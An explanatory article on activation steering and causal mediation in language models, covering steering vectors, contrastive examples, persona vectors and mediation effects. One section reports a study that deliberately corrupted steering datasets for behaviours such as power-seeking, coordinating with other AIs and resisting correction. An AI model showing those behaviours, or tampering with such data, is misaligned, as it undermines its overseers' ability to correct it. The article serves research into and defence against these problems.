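# Activation steering and causal mediation in language models

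## What activations are and how a steering intervention changes them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. The weights, which are learned in training, stay the same, and the effect ends when the alteration ends. Causal mediation analysis, which comes from the statistical study of cause and effect, measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Researchers apply it to language models to find out which internal parts carry the prompt's effect on the answer. Both techniques change a vector inside a running model and let the rest of the computation continue.

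*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) provides the example used throughout. It starts from two prompts, "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?". The prose prompt leads to an answer that begins "Time is the unstoppable flow of events", and the verse prompt leads to "River without end, time flows silent through". The steering task is to make the model answer the prose prompt in verse.

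### From a prompt to a probability

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The prose prompt has eight tokens, and "unstoppable" in the answer has three ("un", "stopp", "able"). The model then looks up a vector for each token. The vector is a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in much early steering work, and 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

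The layers of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, come in a stack: 48 in GPT-2 XL, 32 in Llama 2 7B. Each one adds to the stream twice. Write $h_{l,i}$ for the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$. Slightly simplified from the equations that Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, give for GPT-2, a layer computes

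$$m_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_{l-1,1},\dots,h_{l-1,i})$$

$$h_{l,i} = m_{l,i} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(m_{l,i})$$

The simplification omits a normalisation step that brings each vector to a standard scale before the layer processes it. A layer can only add to the stream, so it can remove something only by adding the opposite vector.

The attention term is a sum over attention heads. A head at token $i$ weighs the streams of that token and all earlier ones, and copies a weighted mixture of their contents to position $i$. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads per layer, so each works with 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers before a matrix maps its output back to the size of the stream. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each token separately, so the word "prose", third in the prompt, can affect the computation at the question mark, where the answer starts, only through the heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues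 give this as their reason for looking for verse and prose in the heads.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final token by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a score for each possible next token, its logit $f_y$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f_{y'})}$$

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a whole response $r$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, and its log-probability is accordingly a sum:

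$$\log p(r \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.01 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.6.

The sum is useful for the verse example because no single word makes a text a poem. A researcher can hold the two answers above fixed and measure how much log-probability the model gives each one after the prose prompt, without a human judge. Longer answers get lower sums whatever their style, so the raw gap between the two means little. The informative measure is how much the gap changes when the researcher changes something inside the model.

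### Changing a vector in the middle of a run

An activation is any vector in the computation above, such as the residual stream at a certain layer and token, or the output of one head there. Stoehr and colleagues index activations by layer, token position and site, where the site is the attention output, MLP output or residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a 19-token prompt produces 912 activations even when counting only one site per layer, and each activation contains 1,600 numbers.

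An intervention runs the model as usual up to one of these places, writes a new value there, and lets the later layers recompute from it. Activations in earlier layers and at earlier tokens don't change, because the earlier layers have already run and earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that the model computes all subsequent components and tokens from the steered vector. An edit at one token therefore affects later layers at that token and, through the attention heads, later tokens. If the edit changes a word of the answer, that word becomes part of the input for the words that follow.

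Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, illustrate this with an invented model whose residual stream at each token is a single number. They want the model to talk about weddings when given the prompt "I love dogs". Just before layer 6, the stream is 20 at "I" and 5 at "dogs". They add 36, the value from a separate run on the word "wedding", to the stream at "I", which makes it 56, and leave "dogs" unchanged. The later layers use the altered stream at "I" when they compute the stream at "dogs", so the final value at "dogs", which determines the next word, is 15 instead of 12. Real transformers show the same pattern.

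### Four operations

Let $h$ be the activation the model would have had and $h'$ the value the researcher puts in its place. The commonest choice is to add a vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the model runs unchanged. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction, so if adding a vector turns prose into verse, subtracting it should turn verse into prose. In the example, $v$ is roughly the average activation on verse prompts minus the average on prose prompts. The next section describes how to build it.

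Researchers used a similar method earlier in image generation, shifting activations along a direction that corresponds to smiling faces. For text, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) used a separate classifier to push a model's activations toward an attribute, and Subramani and colleagues (2022) searched for steering vectors by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs no such search. It subtracts the activations on one prompt ("Hate") from those on another ("Love") and adds the difference to the activations in later runs. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). This method averages the differences over hundreds of such pairs to get a less noisy vector.

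A researcher can also overwrite the activation with a stored value:

$$h' = c$$

The stored value may come from one other run. Copying a head's output on "Talk in verse. What is time?" into the same head during the run on the prose prompt is called activation patching. The value may also be an average over many verse prompts, or zero, which switches the head off. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use single runs and zeros to score heads, and a scaled average as one of their ways to steer. Overwriting discards the head's original output, which adding a vector would only shift. Little is lost when the two prompts differ in one word. But if a head carries both the style and the subject of the answer, overwriting it with an average over poems about truth, rain and time would bring in the verse style and blur the subject.

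Removing the component of $h$ along a direction is more selective. With $u$ a vector of length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Removing the component of $h = (3, 4)$ along $u = (1, 0)$ gives $(0, 4)$. An activation with no component along $u$ is left unchanged, whereas adding $-\alpha u$ shifts every activation by the same amount. Removing a verse direction should make the answer to a verse prompt less poetic. It should have almost no effect on the prose prompt, so it is a poor way to get a poem from that prompt.

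Activation scaling, the proposal of Stoehr and colleagues, multiplies what the model has already computed:

$$h' = (1 + \beta s)\,h$$

Each location in the network gets one number $s$, fitted by gradient descent, and a shared factor $\beta$ sets the strength and sign for all of them. A product $\beta s$ of 0.5 makes the activation 1.5 times as long, −1 sets it to zero, and anything below −1 reverses its direction. Scaling only changes how much each part contributes to the sum, so it cannot add a direction that is absent from the activation.

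Scaling alone is enough for some simple tasks. Stoehr and colleagues tested it on prompts with two competing single-token answers, such as one that falsely states that Germany's capital is Paris and then asks what the capital is. They wanted an intervention to flip the model's choice between the two answers in either direction, leave the probabilities of other tokens unchanged, and act at few places in the model. Scaling and adding vectors balanced the first two goals about equally well, but for a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, scaling requires fitting 912 parameters, while adding vectors requires 1,459,200.

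Whether the two methods perform similarly depends on the settings, though. One comparison on GPT-2 Small used the same settings for both methods and a score where 0 means that every answer flips. Added vectors scored −0.12 on new prompts, while scaling scored only −1.57. With a reworded template, both did badly (−2.16 and −2.66). The largest models in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the results are not evidence about long answers such as poems, which require much more than a swap between Berlin and Paris.

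### Where, at which tokens and how strongly

None of the four formulas specifies which vector to change. The residual stream is the usual target because everything passes through it. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) compared it with three other sites in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering worked at all four sites, but worked best in the residual stream. On social bias benchmarks, it raised accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points at the attention output, 3.8 at the MLP and 2.1 at the normalisation step after attention, compared with 10.1 for the best variant in the residual stream. Intervening on individual attention heads gives finer control but requires choosing which heads to change, and mediation scores are one way to choose them. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried sets ranging from the top 1% of heads to all of them.

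The best layer varies too. In GPT-2 XL, Turner and colleagues found that a vector for weddings had some effect at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective in later layers. At layer 6, wedding words appeared in over 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without steering. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the best layer separately for seven behaviours in four models. The best layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. A layer that works in one model is therefore only a first guess for another.

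Interventions also differ in which token positions they change. Activation addition changes the start of the prompt. Contrastive activation addition changes every position after the prompt but none within it, and Cui and Chen likewise add their vector for every token the model produces. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead compute a separate vector for each position of the prompt and apply it there. This is possible because their verse and prose prompts line up word for word.

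In the verse example, an edit to the prompt changes activations at eight positions. It affects the answer only to the extent that attention heads read from those positions, much as they would read a changed instruction. An edit at every generated token acts directly on the whole poem, so a poem of two hundred tokens is edited two hundred times. This can maintain a style over a long answer, but the edits continue at full strength even after the answer has become a poem.

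Stoehr and colleagues stress that vectors tied to prompt positions require a new prompt to have the same length as the old one and ideally the same syntax. Researchers avoid this restriction by intervening only at the last token or by using one vector at every position. Stoehr and colleagues also tried computing each scaling factor from the activation it multiplies, so that the intervention targets the relevant token automatically in a prompt of any length.

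The strength $\alpha$ is the setting that most often goes wrong. Too small a value has no effect, and too large a value makes the text incoherent. Turner and colleagues mostly used values below 15; at 100, their wedding vector produced broken sentences that kept returning to the speaker's wedding. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues varied both $\alpha$ and the share of heads across 16,200 experimental settings. Success rose with each, levelled off and then dropped, at a point that depended on the task. A fixed strength also applies the same steering to every input. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) argue that this harms performance where steering is unnecessary. They vary the strength by input and by layer, intervening strongly only when they detect the behaviour they want to suppress.

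The value of $\alpha$ on its own says little about how hard a push is. Steering vectors differ in length from one behaviour and layer to the next, and so does the residual stream. Turner and colleagues found it much shorter in the early layers of GPT-2 XL than in later ones, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2. Raj therefore reports a relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer:

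$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v \rVert}{r_l}$$

Suppose the steering vector has length 8, $\alpha$ is 2 and the stream has a typical length of 80. The addition then has length 16, and its relative strength is 0.2. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, adding it turns the stream by about 11 degrees and makes it about 2% longer. At an early layer where the stream has length 20, the same vector and $\alpha$ give a relative strength of 0.8, which is a very different intervention.

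Relative strength makes doses comparable by correcting for the size of the stream, but the same dose can still have a larger effect at some depths than at others. Raj steered one behaviour at seven depths, always at a relative strength of 0.2, and measured the shift in another behaviour. On a scale where 1 is certainty, the average shift was about 0.036 at a little over two-fifths of the way through the network, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

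### Control and measurement

Researchers intervene on activations either to control a model's output or to measure what a component does. When the goal is control, they test whether the output changes as intended, for example whether the model now writes verse. In a typical measurement, described in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), researchers store one attention head's output on one prompt, substitute it for that head's output on a second prompt, and record how much the difference between the logits of two candidate answers changes. A later section uses such scores to define the indirect effect.

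Steering can be combined with a measurement of which components carry its effect. *What's the plan?* (2026) first used a steering vector to change which rhyme Gemma 2 9B was heading for in the second line of a couplet. It then removed the vector and overwrote only two attention heads, at the last token, with the values they had taken in the steered run. In the examples it analysed, this recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering on the output logits, which showed that most of the effect passed through those two heads.

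Measuring a component's effect on a model's output does not guarantee that changing the component will control the model's behavior. A measurement usually involves setting one component to a value that the model produced on a closely matched prompt, then checking a short stretch of output. Control has to work on new prompts and over a whole answer, often with larger changes to activations than any natural input would cause. The rest of the model may also have another way to produce the same result. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, used activation patching to find the attention heads in Gemma-4-26B that matter most for matching relations between objects. Setting the three strongest heads to zero reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance, but with those heads still at zero, accuracy returned to 100% when the model could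 write out its reasoning first. The measurement was right about direct answers, but disabling those heads did not remove the model's ability to match relations.

Reading a property from a component is weaker evidence still. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for steering a model toward correct reasoning, starts from the observation that many attention heads carry a signal of whether an answer is correct, but very few change the answer when a researcher intervenes on them.

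Stoehr and colleagues treat an effective intervention as necessary but not sufficient to establish that a behaviour is located in a certain place. If a vector at layer 13 turns prose into verse, a different vector, or the same one at layer 15, might do so too. When they fitted steering vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time.

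## How a steering vector is derived from contrasting examples

The most common way to build a steering vector is difference-in-means. A researcher collects one set of examples that show the behaviour and another set that don't, runs the model on both, and subtracts the second set's average activation from the first's. This involves no fitting, so the same recorded activations always give the same vector. Researchers do most of the work, and make most of the mistakes, when choosing the examples and deciding where to read the activations.

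### Difference-in-means step by step

*Persona Non Grata* (2026), a safety study of models with assigned personalities, builds vectors for the Big Five personality traits. For each trait the researchers made 200 pairs of sentences, one showing the high pole of the trait and the other the low pole. They ran the model on every sentence and recorded the residual stream at the last token, layer by layer. With $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the two activations of pair $i$, the vector at a given layer is

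$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-$$

The two expressions are equal, so pairing doesn't change the result. Pairing still helps because it leads the researcher to write examples that differ in little besides the trait. The last step divides the vector by its length, so that only $\alpha$ determines how far the model's activations move.

The researchers approximate the low pole by reversing the vector's sign. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes work by Feng and colleagues that derived the two poles separately. Their "outgoing" and "solitary" vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.843. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The "solitary" vector was therefore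 about 33 degrees away from the exact opposite of "outgoing".

Contrast pairs can also come from existing test questions. In *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, Wang, Yang and Peng (2025) join each multiple-choice question once to its correct answer and once to a random wrong one. They too read activations at the last token, reasoning that this token usually summarises the whole sequence.

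A steering vector becomes stable with relatively few pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from random subsets with a reference vector built from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, so the similarity is somewhat higher than it would be with new pairs. High similarity also shows only that the average has stabilised, which happens just as quickly when the contrast is badly chosen.

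### Confounded contrasts

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first standing for "verse" and the second for "length". The verse examples average (5, 3) and the prose examples (1, 1), so

$$v = (5, 3) - (1, 1) = (4, 2)$$

Adding this vector to a typical prose activation (1, 1) gives (5, 3), and the answer becomes more poetic and longer. The vector changes length because the poems in the first set happened to be longer than the prose. If the researcher replaces them with poems as short as the prose answers, the verse average becomes (5, 1) and the vector becomes (4, 0), which is 27 degrees from the first vector and changes only verse. Features that both sets share cancel, so a third number for "about time" that averaged 6 in both would come out as 0.

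Researchers can't inspect a real vector of 4,096 numbers this way, because a concept usually corresponds to a direction across many of those numbers. They have to control for the confound when choosing examples, and they can match only the features they have thought of. *Persona Non Grata* matched its pairs for length, topic and sentence structure. Other published pairs are less closely matched. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates formality with "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These also differ in medium and reader, and probably in length, so a vector from such pairs might make an answer formal partly by making it more like an email.

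Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately added a confound to training data to measure how much it harms a steering vector. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single group. They computed the vectors with a variant of difference-in-means that subtracts the average over all concepts instead of the average over one contrasting set. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the overrepresented topic's direction, so it was mostly a topic vector. The steering score, which combines presence of the concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from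 the vector raised the score to 0.583.

That repair requires knowing the topic direction. The method Xenos and colleagues propose estimates what to remove from the examples of the other concepts. For each concept $c$ they compute a scatter matrix $S_c$, which records how far its activations lie from the common centre in every direction. For a target concept $t$ they form

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{others}}$$

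where $r$ sets how heavily variation in the other concepts counts against a direction. They keep the leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, the directions in which the target's activations spread out most relative to the others', and project the steering vector onto them. If the other classes vary widely in length and hardly at all in verse, this turns (4, 2) into (4, 0). On the skewed set the projected vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic and scored 0.543. The method needs labelled examples of several other concepts, and it can't detect a confound that none of them shows.

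*Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) keeps the text the same and changes the model instead. The method trains a LoRA adapter, a small update to the weights, on formal texts. It then runs each text through the model with and without the adapter and takes the difference between the activations. Because both runs use the same text, the method doesn't need pairs of texts that differ only in style. It does require training, and the vector contains whatever the adapter learned from its corpus. To limit what the adapter learns to style, the training objective pulls the activations of formal texts together and pushes those of informal texts away.

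### Alternatives to subtracting averages

Other methods find the direction by optimisation. This section describes what each one optimises and what data it needs, and a later section compares how well they steer.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of length 1 along which a set of vectors $x_i$ varies most:

$$u = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_i \left(u \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\right)^2$$

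The $x_i$ are usually the differences within contrast pairs, so PCA needs the same data as difference-in-means. The sign of the principal component is arbitrary, and researchers fix it by comparing the component with the average difference. The two methods can give completely different directions. For example, four pairs might have differences (4, 6), (4, −6), (4, 6) and (4, −6), where the verse example is always more poetic by 4 but is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest. The average is (4, 0). But the first number never varies, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which is pure length. PCA finds the behaviour only when the pairs vary mainly in how strongly they show it.

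A linear probe is a classifier that predicts from an activation whether the text is verse:

$$p(\text{verse} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training maximises the log-probability of the correct labels, which requires labelled examples but no pairs. The learned weights $w$ become the steering vector, which points in the direction that best separates the classes. If the two numbers in the example are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in both classes, the best weight for each is its average difference divided by its variance. With the confounded differences of 4 for verse and 2 for length, and variances of 4 and 1, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The probe gives length more weight because length is less noisy, which makes the probe a good classifier but its weights a poor steering vector for producing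 a poem.

Researchers can also train the vector on the model's output, leaving the weights frozen and adjusting only $v$ by gradient descent. With a language-modelling loss, the objective is to make a target text more probable after a set of prompts, and there is no need for a contrasting set. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) follows a method by Morgulis and Hewitt and fits one vector per layer, which it adds at every token. The prompts are ten questions and the target text is just the name of a trait. A preference loss needs two responses to each prompt, a preferred one $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$. Write $\Delta(r)$ for the increase in the log-probability of $r$ when the vector is added. A standard form of the loss is then

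$$L(v) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta(r^+) - \Delta(r^-)\right]\right)$$

which falls as the vector raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon further gains stop counting. Training of this kind optimises the output directly, whereas difference-in-means never looks at what the vector does to the output.

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns an edit that depends on the activation. Its low-rank version is

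$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ has a few rows, each a direction in activation space. $Rh$ gives the activation's current values along those directions, and $Wh + b$ gives the values that should replace them. Gradient descent fits $R$, $W$ and $b$ on inputs paired with the desired outputs, as in ordinary fine-tuning. If $W$ equals $R$, the formula reduces to adding the constant vector $R^{\top}b$, so an ordinary steering vector is a special case. For an activation of 4,096 numbers and four directions, ReFT fits 32,772 parameters at each place it intervenes.

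A sparse autoencoder learns its directions before anyone has chosen a behaviour. It approximates each activation by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i a_i(h)\,d_i$$

Training uses activations from a large body of unlabelled text and minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty that keeps most of the $a_i$ at zero. To steer, a researcher looks for a feature that is active on verse but not on prose, and adds its direction $d_i$. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, select the features that their examples activate consistently. Selecting a feature takes few examples, but someone must first train a dictionary for each model and layer.

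The average difference can also be used to choose which numbers to change. Wang and colleagues' adaptive method finds the entries with the largest average differences and, for each new input, multiplies that input's own values there by $1 + \delta$. In the two-number example, the average difference (4, 0) selects the first number. With $\delta = 0.5$, an activation (2, 3) becomes (3, 3), and (−2, 3) becomes (−3, 3). The second edit moves the activation away from verse because the method scales the input's own value, whatever its sign.

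### Persona vectors: from a description to a vector

Writing hundreds of matched pairs for every behaviour is slow. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the process in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their method takes only a trait's name and a short description as input, for example "poetic: answers in verse". Several groups have since reimplemented it.

1. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. In the version by Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, there are five instructions in each direction. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) the same request also produces a scoring guide for the trait.
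2. The model that the researcher wants to steer answers a set of questions under both kinds of instruction. Wu and Henriksson use 20 questions. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses 40, with three answers to each.
3. Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researcher discards answers in which the model ignored its instruction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps encouraged answers that score at least 50 and discouraged answers that score at most 50. Wu and Henriksson also require a score of at least 50 for coherence.
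4. The researcher records the residual stream at every layer and averages it over the tokens of each answer, leaving out the prompt.
5. At each layer, the average over the discouraged answers is subtracted from the average over the encouraged ones.
6. Steering tests determine which layer's vector to use. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* tries every second layer in its larger models at $\alpha = 2$ and picks the one with the strongest trait among those that keep coherence at 50 or above. Wu and Henriksson skip the search and take a layer about halfway through the model.

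Automation makes very large collections of vectors possible. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, used the pipeline's instruction generator to build vectors for 240 traits. But automation doesn't remove confounds. Both sets of responses answer the same questions, which largely controls for topic, but the filter checks only for the trait and sometimes coherence. If the model's poems are consistently shorter than its prose answers, the vector will contain that difference too.

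### Reading activations before the behaviour appears

Persona vectors come from tokens where the trait is already visible in the text. Ye and colleagues tested whether those tokens are a good source for the vector. They kept the intervention fixed and changed only the text and token positions used to build the vector. The tasks were mentioning a given concept such as coffee (11 targets), adopting a persona or style (7 targets), refusing to answer, and writing readable nonsense. A steered answer counted as a success if a judge model found both the target behaviour and normal, readable text.

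For an emoji-heavy style, the text could be an instruction to use emojis plus a question, that prompt plus an emoji-heavy answer, or the answer alone. The table shows success rates averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each and several ways of turning activations into a vector.

| Text given to the model | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
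| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best place to take activations from is the end of a prompt with no answer, where the model has processed the instruction and is about to write its first word. Ye and colleagues call this an execution-boundary state. Averaging over the prompt and answer together is second best. Their explanation is that a model halfway through an emoji-heavy answer is still preparing to write more emojis, so the average includes some of the useful states. Using text that consists only of the behaviour works worst.

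They checked this explanation on 16 tasks where the preparation ends as soon as the answer appears, such as giving the antonym of "big". Vectors read just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer. They also took the vectors built from prompts and answers together and removed the component along a direction derived from boundary states. This lowered success from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama 3.1 8B.

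Averaging over answers can still work. In the *Causal-Steer* experiments, Wang and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to steer Qwen2.5 7B toward more complex explanations, and the difficulty score rose from 5.37 to 8.00 out of 10 when they averaged over tokens. Averaging also performs best in the middle row of the table. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Chen and colleagues, who compared source texts for a few persona traits, reached a different conclusion.

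The strongest sources in the study were prompts that stop just short of the behaviour. For the concept "dog", such a prompt contains an instruction to answer with a sentence about dogs, three example answers that mention one, and a final question whose answer breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" reflects the preparation for "dog", but also the chat format, the question and the unfinished sentence. Tail subtraction removes this shared material. The researcher runs the model again on the tail alone, meaning the final question and the unfinished answer without the instruction and examples, and subtracts the activation at the same token:

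$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{full}} - h_i^{\text{tail}}\right)$$

The two activations had a lot in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Removing the common part helped in all three models. For vectors built by averaging, success in Gemma was 0.288 with no subtraction, 0.601 with ordinary contrasting examples subtracted, and 0.863 with tail subtraction. The figures were 0.406, 0.584 and 0.725 in Qwen, and 0.168, 0.348 and 0.546 in Llama.

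Tail subtraction is a strict form of matching, since both texts end in exactly the same words. But the texts still differ in more than the target, because the full prompt has an earlier conversation and the tail has none. The success rates are optimistic, because each is the best result over a grid of layers and strengths. When Ye and colleagues chose these settings on separate questions, boundary states still beat averages over answers, but they did not test tail subtraction this way.

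### Corrupted examples

Automatically generated datasets contain errors, and someone could tamper with them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 40% of the 800 training pairs for each of six behaviours, including power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. They replaced pairs with random characters, swapped the labels, or inserted pairs for a different behaviour.

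The arithmetic of averages predicts what each kind of corruption does to the vector. Random text has about the same average in both sets and cancels, so corrupting a share $p$ of the pairs shortens the vector to $1 - p$ of its length. At 30%, (4, 0) becomes (2.8, 0). A swapped pair counts against the behaviour, so mislabelling leaves $1 - 2p$ of the length: (1.6, 0) at 30%, and nothing at 50%. The direction survives in both cases. Pairs for another behaviour with vector $w$ give

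$$v' = (1 - p)\,v + p\,w$$

which changes the angle as well. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine similarity of −0.67. If they were equally long, replacing 30% of the pairs would turn the vector by 24 degrees and cut its length to 55%. With power-seeking, where the similarity was 0.80, the turn would be 11 degrees and the length 96%.

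The measured vectors followed this pattern. Random and mislabelled pairs mainly shortened them, mislabelled pairs much more so, while pairs for another behaviour changed both length and direction. Steering tolerated all three kinds of corruption up to 10–20% of the data. Random text did little harm even at 40%, but mislabelling clearly weakened steering beyond 20%. A larger $\alpha$ can compensate for most of that weakening. With 30% of pairs mislabelled, 2.5 times the strength restores the original push. A larger $\alpha$ can't correct a change of direction, and pairs for another behaviour often made the model show that behaviour as well. This effect was less consistent in the two 7B models, where the other behaviour sometimes didn't increase.

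A robust average can undo part of the damage. The Lee–Valiant estimator uses the ordinary average to locate the central part of the data, gives points outside it less weight the further away they are, and averages again. With up to 30% corruption by random text, steering worked as well as with clean data. With mislabelled pairs, steering came close to the clean result except at 40% corruption, mostly because the estimator restored the vector's length. The estimator also worked well against inserted behaviours that pointed roughly the opposite way. The other robust estimators tested mostly did no better than the ordinary average.

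The estimator has more difficulty separating similar behaviours. When the team inserted power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the estimator treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as the outliers, and the corrected vector was closer to power-seeking than the uncorrected one. In further tests on mislabelled pairs and on opposed behaviours, using 8,068 training examples reduced the variation between runs, but the estimator still recovered only part of the loss.

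## How causal mediation measures what a component contributes

A steering vector records how activations differ between verse and prose. The difference alone doesn't show that the model uses those activations when it answers. Causal mediation analysis tests this by intervening on the activations.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first published in 2001), explains causal mediation with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

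In the verse example, the prompt takes the place of the drug and an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Let $x$ be the prose prompt and $x'$ the verse prompt. Write $Z(x)$ for the value the head takes on prompt $x$, and $Y(x, z)$ for the output when the model gets prompt $x$ and a researcher sets the head to $z$. If nobody touches the head, the output is $Y(x) = Y(x, Z(x))$. The output has to be a single number, such as the log-probability of the verse answer minus that of the prose answer. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are then

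$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x') - Y(x)$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x', Z(x)) - Y(x)$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x)$$

To measure the total effect, researchers run the model on the verse prompt and let every component respond to it. For the direct effect, they run it on the verse prompt but hold the head at its value from the prose prompt. For the indirect effect, they run it on the prose prompt and set only the head to its value from the verse prompt, as in activation patching. An early head's indirect effect includes its effects through later layers. Researchers usually average these effects over many prompt pairs.

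The word "natural" means that the mediator takes a value it would have had under one of the two prompts. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at the same chosen value $z$ in both runs, giving $Y(x', z) - Y(x, z)$. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, which works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would not take aspirin without the treatment. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is positive.

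Pearl also defines effects along a single path. Suppose one head feeds a second head and also adds to the output directly. To isolate the path through the second head, a researcher gives the second head the first head's verse value, while everything else still receives the first head's prose value. In language models this is called path patching.

### Why the same effects are hard to measure in people

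The term $Y(x', Z(x))$ is the outcome for a treated patient who takes exactly as much aspirin as he would have taken untreated. Nobody can observe that amount while treating him. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. They also showed that the most common method, statistical adjustment for the mediator, can give biased results, because people who take aspirin may differ from people who don't in ways that also affect the disease.

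Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, discuss a trial of quitting smoking, with high blood pressure after one month as the mediator and a heart attack within three months as the outcome. The natural direct effect compares quitting with continuing to smoke while each person's blood pressure stays at the level it would have had after quitting. No randomised experiment on these three variables can measure this effect without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that a person's outcome under one treatment is statistically independent of their mediator under the other. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which this assumption is false and makes the estimate wrong, but no experiment on the three variables could reveal the error. Naimi (2014) lists such "cross-world" assumptions among the reasons why natural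 effects are hard to interpret.

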